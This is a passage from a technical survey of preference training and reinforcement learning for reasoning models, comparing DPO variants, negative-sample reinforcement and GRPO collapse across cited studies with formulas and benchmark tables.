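In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of gap between preferred and rejected answers helps a model that reasons at length before answering. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems. The rejected reasoning always came from s1-3B, a small model, while the preferred reasoning came from models of increasing ability, from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B.

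On mathematics, the size of the gap made little difference. Even preferring s1-7B's answers to s1-3B's worked about as well as using verified right-over-wrong pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, although SFT on s1-7B's answers made the model worse. Lee and colleagues think the model was already too good at mathematics to gain much more. On science and code, which weren't in the training data, scores rose steadily with the gap. However, because the rejected answers always came from the same model, a wider gap also meant better preferred answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

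They then tested whether the improvement depends on which final answers are correct. Using answers from a single model, they built pairs with all four combinations of right and wrong preferred and rejected answers. Every combination raised mathematics accuracy, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. In science, pairs with a wrong rejected answer did slightly better than those with a right one (about 57.2% against 56.7%). This difference fits the view in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected answer can dominate training, but half a point is weak evidence.

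Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning. But some of the gain may come from DPO on almost any pairs of this kind, which a run with random labels would have tested. They do have other evidence for their view. A judge model rated each piece of reasoning on five qualities, and for each quality, they kept the pairs with the widest gap in ratings. Selecting by step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before, usually worked best. With 5,000 pairs selected this way, the model did about as well as with all 16,500.

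### Weak rejected answers in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) used the idea in a full training recipe for a family of open models. The paper reports that its reasoning models had stopped benefiting from imitation, and that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made them worse. So the developers used Qwen3 32B's answers as the preferred responses and paired them with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. They filtered only the preferred answers, since a faulty rejected answer might make the contrast more useful.

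This DPO stage used up to 200,000 prompts and came between SFT and reinforcement learning. The scores just before and after it were:

| Benchmark | 32B model, before and after DPO | 7B model, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2, 70.7 | 57.6, 62.7 |
| MATH | 95.6, 95.9 | 94.4, 92.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8, 81.9 | 67.8, 75.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5, 74.5 | 57.9, 60.6 |
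| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1, 37.0 | 20.8, 24.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3, 85.2 | 74.9, 74.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1, 78.6 | 43.9, 50.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9, 80.6 | 77.9, 75.9 |

Most scores rose, and knowledge held steady or improved. Scores on IFEval, which tests the ability to follow precise instructions, fell in both models by more than the usual variation between runs of about 0.9 points. Reinforcement learning later raised them to 89.0 and 88.2. The developers also found that reinforcement learning gave better results after DPO than directly after SFT.

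Olmo 3 used preferred answers from a strong model, so it doesn't test whether pairs in which both answers come from weak models are enough. It does show that training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers helped where training the model to imitate the same preferred answers had failed.

Some models need adjustments before they can benefit from this data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the 7B version of the dataset for DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. At first, accuracy fell below its post-SFT level. DPO improved the answers and preserved reasoning only after the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts.

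### Counting wrong answers one by one

In DPO every rejected answer arrives with a preferred one, so nobody can vary the number of each separately. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret got around this with two copies of a model. They trained one on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the other on wrong answers, both with ordinary SFT. The combined system, called Likra, picks the answer $y$ to question $x$ with the highest score

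$$\log \pi_{\text{right}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)$$

Neither copy receives a negative gradient. The wrong answers count against an option only when the system subtracts the second term.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training and 66% after SFT on 6,615 correct answers. Likra, which also used an equal number of wrong answers, scored 81%. Most of the gain came between about 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points in only eight more training updates. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Likra did almost as well when the untrained model replaced the copy trained on correct answers.

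Wrong answers helped even when they weren't plausible. A plausible wrong answer, or near-miss, is one like "salt water" for a question that asks which substance is a compound, where the correct answer is table salt. Wrong answers borrowed from other science questions helped less than near-misses. Even answers from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to 70%, still better than SFT.

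Eight updates are too few to teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already knew the answers and that the wrong examples helped it tell them apart from plausible alternatives. The subtraction may also help, even when the wrong answers are nonsense, because it cancels whatever makes an answer likely under both copies, such as common wording. Likra can't easily generate text, so these results show how much information wrong answers contain, but not how much of it DPO would extract.

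### Whether the preferred answer matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the preferred answers matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters little, which is nearly the opposite of what Geng and colleagues concluded. The disagreement can't come from the starting model, because both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

In this study, a reward model sorted five answers to each prompt into tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. The researchers then varied one side of the pair while keeping the other fixed. On the larger of their two datasets, with about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, moving one side by three tiers had these effects:

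| Benchmark | Preferred answer improves from low to best | Rejected answer worsens from high to worst |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +10.7 | +2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.1 | +3.5 |
| MMLU | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| IFEval | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.1 | +1.4 |

The choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement. The preferred answer mattered most on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat answers, but the rejected answer mattered at least as much on the last two benchmarks. Geng and colleagues relied on an average of 11 benchmarks, only one of which was AlpacaEval 2. On the smaller dataset, however, the rejected answer's tier made little difference on any benchmark.

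The quality of the data explains more. Another test in the study compared SFT on the best answers with a form of DPO that used the same preferred answers and took the rejected ones from the model in training. The results were similar, with AlpacaEval 2 scores rising from 12.7 to 35.8 with SFT and 37.6 with DPO. When the preferred answers are that much better than the model's own, imitating them gives most of the gain. Geng and colleagues were mainly interested in preferred answers that are no better than the model's own, where imitation fails and any gain has to come from the contrast with the rejected answers. Their results also suggest that once the gap between preferred and rejected answers is wide enough, making the rejected answers worse adds nothing.

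The study's theory even allows for delta learning. If preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model checks its work in half of its answers, the source of the preferred answers does so in 30%, and the source of the rejected ones in 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a trained model that checks its work in 79% of its answers, well above either source. A smaller $\beta$ pushes the figure higher, much as in the headings example.

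Findings still conflict on how much the quality of the preferred answer matters. Geng and colleagues found little gain from using preferred answers better than the model's own, while in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising as the preferred answers improved. The two groups measured answer quality on different scales, so it is hard to tell whether they tested the same range.

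### When the difference is mostly style

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) challenge the hypothesis more directly in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took preference data made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced those answers with ones from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. Training on the original data raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Single-pair data also did worse than the original across six other starting models, with up to eight billion parameters.

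They blame differences in style between the two models. If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, then a model that chooses whichever answer has bullet points, and guesses when both or neither do, picks the preferred answer 80% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. In one of their datasets, simple formatting features perfectly separated the preferred from the rejected answers to mathematics problems. Models trained on data from a single pair of models learned to tell preferred from rejected answers far more often than models trained on the original data, but improved less on benchmarks.

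If this is right, using more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tried nine models, ranked by benchmark scores, and three of four starting models improved more than they had with single pairs. The gains were well below those from the judged data. The researchers didn't remove the style differences directly, so the cause isn't certain.

Curci and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data on two starting models. Curci and colleagues didn't test the successful Qwen 2.5 pair, and length may be one relevant difference. In that pair the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average, while in the new Qwen3 pairs they were longer over 80% of the time, which a model could easily learn as a shortcut. But the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and did poorly too. One of the new pairs used the same two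 models as Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, with their lengthy reasoning switched off. Perhaps reasoning gives a large model more ways to be better than a small one, and not just different. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without reasoning, the developers mixed these kinds of pairs with judged answers from many models, and *Olmo 3* reports that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

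## Reinforcement learning from wrong answers only

Reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so researchers can leave the correct ones out and see what a model learns from wrong answers alone.

The usual setting is mathematics. A model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final results, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass and lowers the probability of those that fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

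### Rewards relative to a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this. Lambert describes it as similar to PPO but without PPO's second network, which estimates how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO instead compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

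The update pushes the probability of every token in the answer up if $A_i$ is positive and down if it is negative. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and a share $p$ of the answers are correct, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, each correct one gets 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the update pushes down strongly on a rare mistake on an easy problem. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, they produce no update.

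The upward and downward pushes always have the same total strength. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO with such rewards amounts to preference training between the group of correct answers and the group of wrong ones. It differs from most DPO training mainly in that the data stay on-policy, because the model keeps generating new answers as it trains.

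### Training on one kind of answer

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split reinforcement learning into two parts. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) trains only on correct answers, raising their probability, while negative sample reinforcement (NSR) trains only on wrong answers, lowering theirs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight sampled answers per problem.

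They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. To estimate it, they sampled $n$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this over the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. A high $k$ favors models whose answers vary. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every $k$, while one that solves each problem in a fifth of its attempts has a pass@1 of 20% but a pass@16 of 97%.

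These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. AIME 2025 is a harder competition with 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only (PSR) | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
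| Wrong answers only (NSR) | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, NSR raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, close to PPO's 13.4, although no update rewarded a correct answer. PSR also raised pass@1, but its pass@$k$ was lower than the untrained model's from $k = 4$ upwards. Entropy dropped quickly under PSR but stayed close to the untrained model's under NSR. At $k = 256$, NSR only ties with the untrained model on MATH, and its advantage on AIME comes from two problems.

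Qwen3-4B is a neater test because it can either answer directly or reason at length first. Its reasoning mode scores 94.5% in pass@1 and 97.8% in pass@64 on MATH, so Zhu and colleagues knew the model was capable of more than its direct mode showed. They trained and tested it in the direct mode, which reached 94.0% and 98.0% after NSR. GRPO did about as well, with 93.9% and 98.2%, but PSR did not bring out this ability and lowered pass@k on MATH.

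### Which tokens gain from a penalty on a wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues explain these results through the gradient at a single token. Suppose a wrong answer contains token $y$, which has probability $p_y$. NSR changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y = -\,p_y\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\,p_y\, p_v \;\text{ for every other token } v$$

Apart from the extra factor $p_y$, this step is the same as in the four-token softmax example, so the alternatives again gain in proportion to their existing probabilities. The factor matters mainly on average over many samples. The training loss divides each token's probability by its probability at sampling time, which cancels $p_y$ for any one sampled token. But the model seldom samples rare tokens, so they are seldom pushed down. Most pushes fall on fairly likely tokens, and the likely alternatives share the gains without much squeezing.

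The factor $1 - p_y$ limits how much NSR suppresses ordinary language. Most words in a wrong answer are ones that any answer would need, and a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01 when the model samples it. NSR also stops updating the model on a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong.

Training on a wrong answer makes that answer less likely, and the model's existing probabilities determine what replaces it. If the right next step has a probability of one in a million and another wrong step has a probability of 0.3, the wrong step's logit rises 300,000 times as much as the right one's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that NSR refines the knowledge a model already has and doesn't introduce new behaviour. The tie at pass@256 on MATH and the Qwen3-4B result are both consistent with this.

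That limit applies more strictly to single steps than to whole solutions. If a solution needs 20 right choices and the model makes each with a probability of 0.5, it produces the solution about once in a million attempts. At 0.8 per choice, it succeeds about once in 87. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new step.

Training on correct answers that the model writes itself has a similar limit. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that once a valid way of reasoning has dropped out of the samples, reweighting the remaining samples cannot directly restore it. Its remedy is to store correct solutions from the original model and train on them again.

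### Retests on other models

NSR keeps a model's answers varied but can fall slightly behind other methods when $k$ is small. To balance accuracy and variety, Zhu and colleagues put the correct answers back with a small weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

This weighted version, in the last row of the table, matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH and kept nearly all of NSR's advantage at high $k$. Unlike NSR alone, it did not get noticeably worse after hundreds of updates.

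Zhu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics for their size. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the split on three models and compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both kinds of answer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, NSR matched but did not exceed DAPO's pass@32. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason through SFT, training on either kind of answer alone made the model worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the model did not improve steadily under NSR and eventually wrote garbled characters.

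Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to the redistribution of probability that Zhu and colleagues consider a strength. If training keeps lowering the probability of the most likely tokens without raising that of correct ones, some of the probability eventually shifts to tokens that make no sense. Tang and colleagues also found that NSR produced more word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training, and interpreted this as the discovery of new reasoning. But new sequences are weak evidence of discovery, because garbled text also contains them.

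Of the weightings tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones produced the best results on validation problems. A ratio of one-fifth did worse. These ratios aren't directly comparable with Zhu and colleagues' one-tenth, because DAPO already rescales the rewards within each group, but both results support using a mixture that gives wrong answers more weight than correct ones.

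### Correct answers that gain almost nothing

Deng and colleagues looked at what the wrong answers do to the correct ones within a GRPO group. They define lazy likelihood displacement as a case where, for a small constant $\epsilon \ge 0$,

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

This covers correct answers that lose probability, as in DPO, and those that barely gain any even though training is meant to reinforce them.

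Deng and colleagues tested how training on wrong answers affects the probability of correct ones. They sampled eight answers per problem from three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the problems with both correct and wrong answers. For each problem, they made a single GRPO update, starting from the original model each time, and measured the average change in the log probability of the correct answers. In all three models, many correct answers gained very little, and in the distilled DeepSeek model, a significant share lost probability. When the researchers repeated the update without the wrong answers, the gains were much larger, often several times as large on the problems that had gained least.

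The worst-affected problems had wrong answers that were nearly right. In one problem, the task was to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left 29 out when listing the odd ones, and so counted eight instead of nine. Other answers were correct but were marked wrong because of their format. GRPO gives every token in an answer marked wrong the same negative advantage, including the tokens in its correct steps.

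A theorem similar to the one behind the CHES score links the damage to the overlap between the hidden vectors of correct and wrong answers. Deng and colleagues used it to score individual problems and tested the scores on 57 AIME problems. Half of the ten problems with the highest scores were among the ten whose correct answers had gained least, compared with 17.5% expected by chance.

For each token in a wrong answer, their remedy adds up the token's similarity to all the tokens in the correct answers, weighted by how alike the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. If the total exceeds a threshold derived from the correct answers' influence on each other, the remedy reduces the penalty on that token. In the single-update test, they removed the penalty on these tokens completely, and the correct answers gained more on every problem. Removing the penalty from the same number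 of random tokens helped much less.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after full training on MATH.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but weakly supported. The 3B model's improvement comes mostly from about five more correct answers on AMC, a 40-problem competition test, while its scores on two of the larger benchmarks fell.

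Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 39.8% when it trained on correct answers only and 41.1% with ordinary GRPO, which also uses the wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers limited how much the correct answers' probabilities rose but still improved the model, so a small rise in those probabilities is not a reliable sign of poor training.

### Search agents that collapsed

The same effect did far more damage when models learned to use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, sometimes several times per question. With ordinary GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their rewards dropped to zero.

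A falling probability of correct answers was an early sign that training was failing. At first the probability stayed flat while rewards rose. In one run it then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120, although rewards were still rising and the gradients looked normal. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the model began to produce nonsense.

By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers in this task opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO penalised these searches because of a mistake made later. The retrieved text also differs from anything the model would write, which makes the model less sure of what to write next, and this gets worse with each round of searching. According to the theory, penalising a wrong answer that has low probability takes more probability away from similar correct answers. The model then becomes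 less confident in everything it writes, and the next update does more harm. Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral. Entropy rose steeply before the collapse, so probability was spreading out, whereas under DPO it had concentrated on the most likely token.

To stop the spiral, they added a penalty that applies when a search or answer from a response with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely overall. It penalizes only the tokens that caused the fall. A weight of 0.01 delayed one model's collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

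This is fairly good evidence that the falling probabilities helped cause the collapse, though such a penalty also restrains training in general. The 7B base model's average score on seven question-answering tests rose from 35.0% to 48.0%. The 35.0% is from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain probably comes from being able to train for longer. PPO, which is usually more stable in this task, reached 43.1% with the same model.

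### Convincing wrong answers

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) found that convincing wrong answers are more useful to penalise than obvious mistakes, even though nearly correct answers may cause the most interference. They used GRPO in reverse to train a model that writes convincing wrong answers. This model earned the highest reward for a well-formatted answer with a wrong result and reasoning that a reward model rated highly. In one example, the reward model scored the convincing wrong answer 3.34, the correct one 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

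They did not penalise these answers in reinforcement learning itself. They took models that had already been through it and ran DPO, with each model's own correct answers as the preferred responses and the convincing wrong answers as the rejected ones. The table compares the result with DPO on ordinary wrong answers, averaged over seven benchmarks. (The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the same totals by eight.)

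| Model | After reinforcement learning | After DPO, ordinary wrong answers | After DPO, convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The improvements over reinforcement learning are well under a point and could be partly noise. The harm from ordinary wrong answers is clearer, at least for the 3B model. Hamdan and Yuret also found near-misses more useful than implausible wrong answers.

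The rejected answers have to be wrong. When Di and colleagues dropped this requirement and used the resulting answers to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly, its average score on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement, the average rose to 34.5. Without it, some of the rejected answers may have been correct, and penalising a whole correct answer is an extreme version of penalising correct steps.

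These results can be reconciled with the interference that Deng and colleagues measured. A convincing wrong answer shares its form and much of its reasoning with a correct one, so contrasting the two singles out the mistake. But an indiscriminate penalty on the wrong answer also damages the parts they share. In DPO, the upward push on the correct answer partly cancels the downward push on those parts, while NSR has only the downward push. None of these studies tested NSR on convincing wrong answers, where the risk should be greater.

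*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training works better when the wrong answers in a group differ from one another. Its method increases the penalty when they are all the same, and otherwise distributes the penalties according to how surprising each error is.

### When penalising wrong answers works

NSR's good results all come from training on mistakes the model had just made itself. Even in reinforcement learning, that is only approximately true, because developers often make several updates with one large batch of answers, and the later updates use answers from an earlier version of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open model, therefore discards wrong answers, but not correct ones, whose average log probability per token has fallen too far since sampling. This stabilised some training runs. The rule depends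 on an answer's probability rather than on which model wrote it, which suggests that authorship matters mainly as a guide to how likely the current model is to write the answer.

Training a model on its own samples also protects its other abilities, but penalising wrong answers doesn't seem to be the reason. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science and tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved scores on unrelated benchmarks much better than SFT did. They then compared methods with and without on-policy sampling and negative gradients, and the on-policy methods forgot less whether or not they penalised wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the protection mainly to on-policy data.

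Within a single answer, the effect of a penalty depends on each token's probability. Tang and colleagues found that entropy rose when they strengthened the penalty on likely tokens and fell when they strengthened it on unlikely ones. The fall is expected from the squeezing effect. But unlimited penalties aren't safe even when the starting probability is high, as the garbled output of Qwen3-8B-Base shows. Some reinforcement of correct answers seems necessary in longer runs.

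Overlap with correct answers can cause trouble even when the samples are on-policy and likely. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, tried to penalise only what is specific to the mistake. Their method finds the main directions in which the hidden vectors of correct answers vary, then reduces the penalty on any token in a wrong answer whose hidden vector lies mostly along them. They compared it with GRPO and with Zhu and colleagues' weighted objective on six mathematics benchmarks:

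| Model | Before training | GRPO | Weighted objective | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The weighted objective alone produced most of the improvement in every model, and not penalizing the parts that wrong answers share with correct ones added another 1 to 5 points. In mathematics, this overlap therefore seems to reduce how much a model benefits from its wrong answers. For the search agents, overlap was one reason the training run ended, because most wrong answers began with a good search and the retrieved text kept confidence low.

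## Limiting the push on rejected answers, and what it does to benchmark scores

In reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues got better results by reducing the penalty on the parts of a wrong answer that correct answers share. Researchers have changed DPO in similar ways, usually to stop the preferred response from losing probability. These changes also test whether the push against rejected responses damages a model. If it does, weakening the push should raise benchmark scores, but scores should fall if the model learns much from it.

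### Protecting the preferred response

The best-known early fix protected the preferred response rather than limiting the downward push on the rejected one. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues built preference pairs by changing one intermediate result in a correct math solution, so the two responses were nearly identical. DPO made the preferred solutions less likely, mainly at the tokens after the change. Those tokens are the same in both responses, so the loss raises their probability in one context and lowers it in another that is almost the same.

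Write $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the changes in log probability of the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference model. DPO's margin is then $\beta(r^+ - r^-)$. Pal and colleagues' loss, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty from it:

$$m_{\text{DPOP}} = \beta\big[\,r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0,\, -r^+)\,\big]$$

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response falls by 10, the rejected one falls by 50 and DPO's loss is only 0.018. With $\lambda = 5$, DPOP's margin is −1 and its loss is 1.31, so training has to bring the preferred response back up.

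Smaug-72B, which Pal and colleagues trained with this loss, was the first open model to average over 80% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. But it started from a model that already scored close to 80%, and some of the preference pairs came from the training sets of benchmarks on the leaderboard. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how much the penalty contributed.

Meta used two simpler measures for its Llama 3 models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a turn, out of the loss for both responses. With those tokens included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, and Meta suspected this was because the loss was raising and lowering the probability of the same tokens at once. Meta also added an SFT term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep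 its log probability from falling. It reported that both measures made training more stable, but gave no benchmark scores with and without them.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (*TAB-PO*, 2026) retested DPOP on the kind of data it was designed for. They trained models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to extract structured records from text, using pairs in which the preferred and rejected records often differ by only a few tokens. On PV-Miner, a set of clinical communications, DPOP's F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) were within 1.5 points of DPO's for every model. On SciERC, a set of scientific texts, DPOP's scores for linking related items ranged from 2.5 points below DPO's to 4.0 points above.

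Their own method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT term only at tokens of the preferred record to which the model gives a low probability. The smallest model's score for assigning the right codes in PV-Miner was 73.4 after SFT, 68.3 after DPO and 78.8 after TAB-PO. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gain over DPO on the same measure was only 1.6 points. These results suggest that it matters which preferred tokens a loss protects, but they don't show the effect of a weaker push on the rejected response.

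### Multiplying the rejected term by a constant

*DPO-Shift* tests a weaker push in the most direct way, by multiplying the rejected response's term by a number $f$ below 1:

$$m_{\text{shift}} = \beta\,(r^+ - f\, r^-)$$

The paper derives a trade-off for a single training step. Relative to a DPO step, the preferred response's log probability rises by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\, g^+\!\cdot g^-$, where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities. In Llama 3-8B after SFT, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ was positive for 71% of test pairs. The extra change in the margin between the two responses is proportional to $(1-f)\,(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^-\rVert^2)$, which was negative for 82% of pairs. A smaller $f$ should therefore usually make the preferred response more likely and narrow the margin.

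Setting $f$ above 1 is risky. With $f = 1.05$, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text, and the formula suggests why. If both responses lose the same amount of log probability $d$, the margin rises by $0.05\,\beta d$, so the model can lower its loss by making everything in the data less likely, without learning to tell good responses from bad. When $f$ is below 1, an equal fall in both log probabilities raises the loss.

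The researchers trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark.

| Multiplier $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (SFT only) | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Halving the rejected term removed about 45% of DPO's gain over SFT in Llama and about 73% in Qwen. This is fairly strong evidence that the models were learning something useful from the rejected responses. Values of $f$ closer to 1 did slightly better than DPO in Llama, but no fixed value beat DPO in Qwen. Qwen's best score, 7.04, came from raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1. The researchers tried 16 settings per model on a test of only 80 questions, so the best one could easily beat DPO by chance.

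Preferred test responses were much more likely with $f = 0.95$ than with DPO (perplexity 4.5 versus 19.0), but MT-Bench scores at this value of $f$ were no better than DPO's in either model. The modified loss beat DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judge was given a reference answer and told to consider how close each response came to it, which favours a model that keeps such answers likely.

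A multiplier inside the loss also weakens the push on the rejected response only at first, and it makes that push last longer. Suppose the preferred response hasn't changed and the rejected one has fallen by 50, with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's margin is 5, which gives both pushes a weight of 0.00067. With $f = 0.5$, the margin is only 2.5 and the shared weight is 0.0076. The rejected response gets half of that, 0.0038, which is almost six times its weight under DPO. The preferred response gets the full 0.0076, about 11 times its weight under DPO.

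### Fading the push on improbable answers

*Gradient-Gated DPO* replaces the constant with a gate $g$ that depends on how likely the rejected response currently is:

$$m_{\text{gate}} = \beta\,(r^+ - g\, r^-), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,s - \tau\,]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the typical probability of a token in the rejected response, calculated as a geometric mean. With the default settings, $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The model therefore gets almost the full DPO push against responses it could plausibly write and very little against those it wouldn't. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead. With its default settings, this gate never drops below 0.44.

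The main experiment trained Pythia-410M for about five epochs on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table shows average changes in log probability.

| Loss | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
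| Gated DPO, typical token | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, unlikely tokens | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

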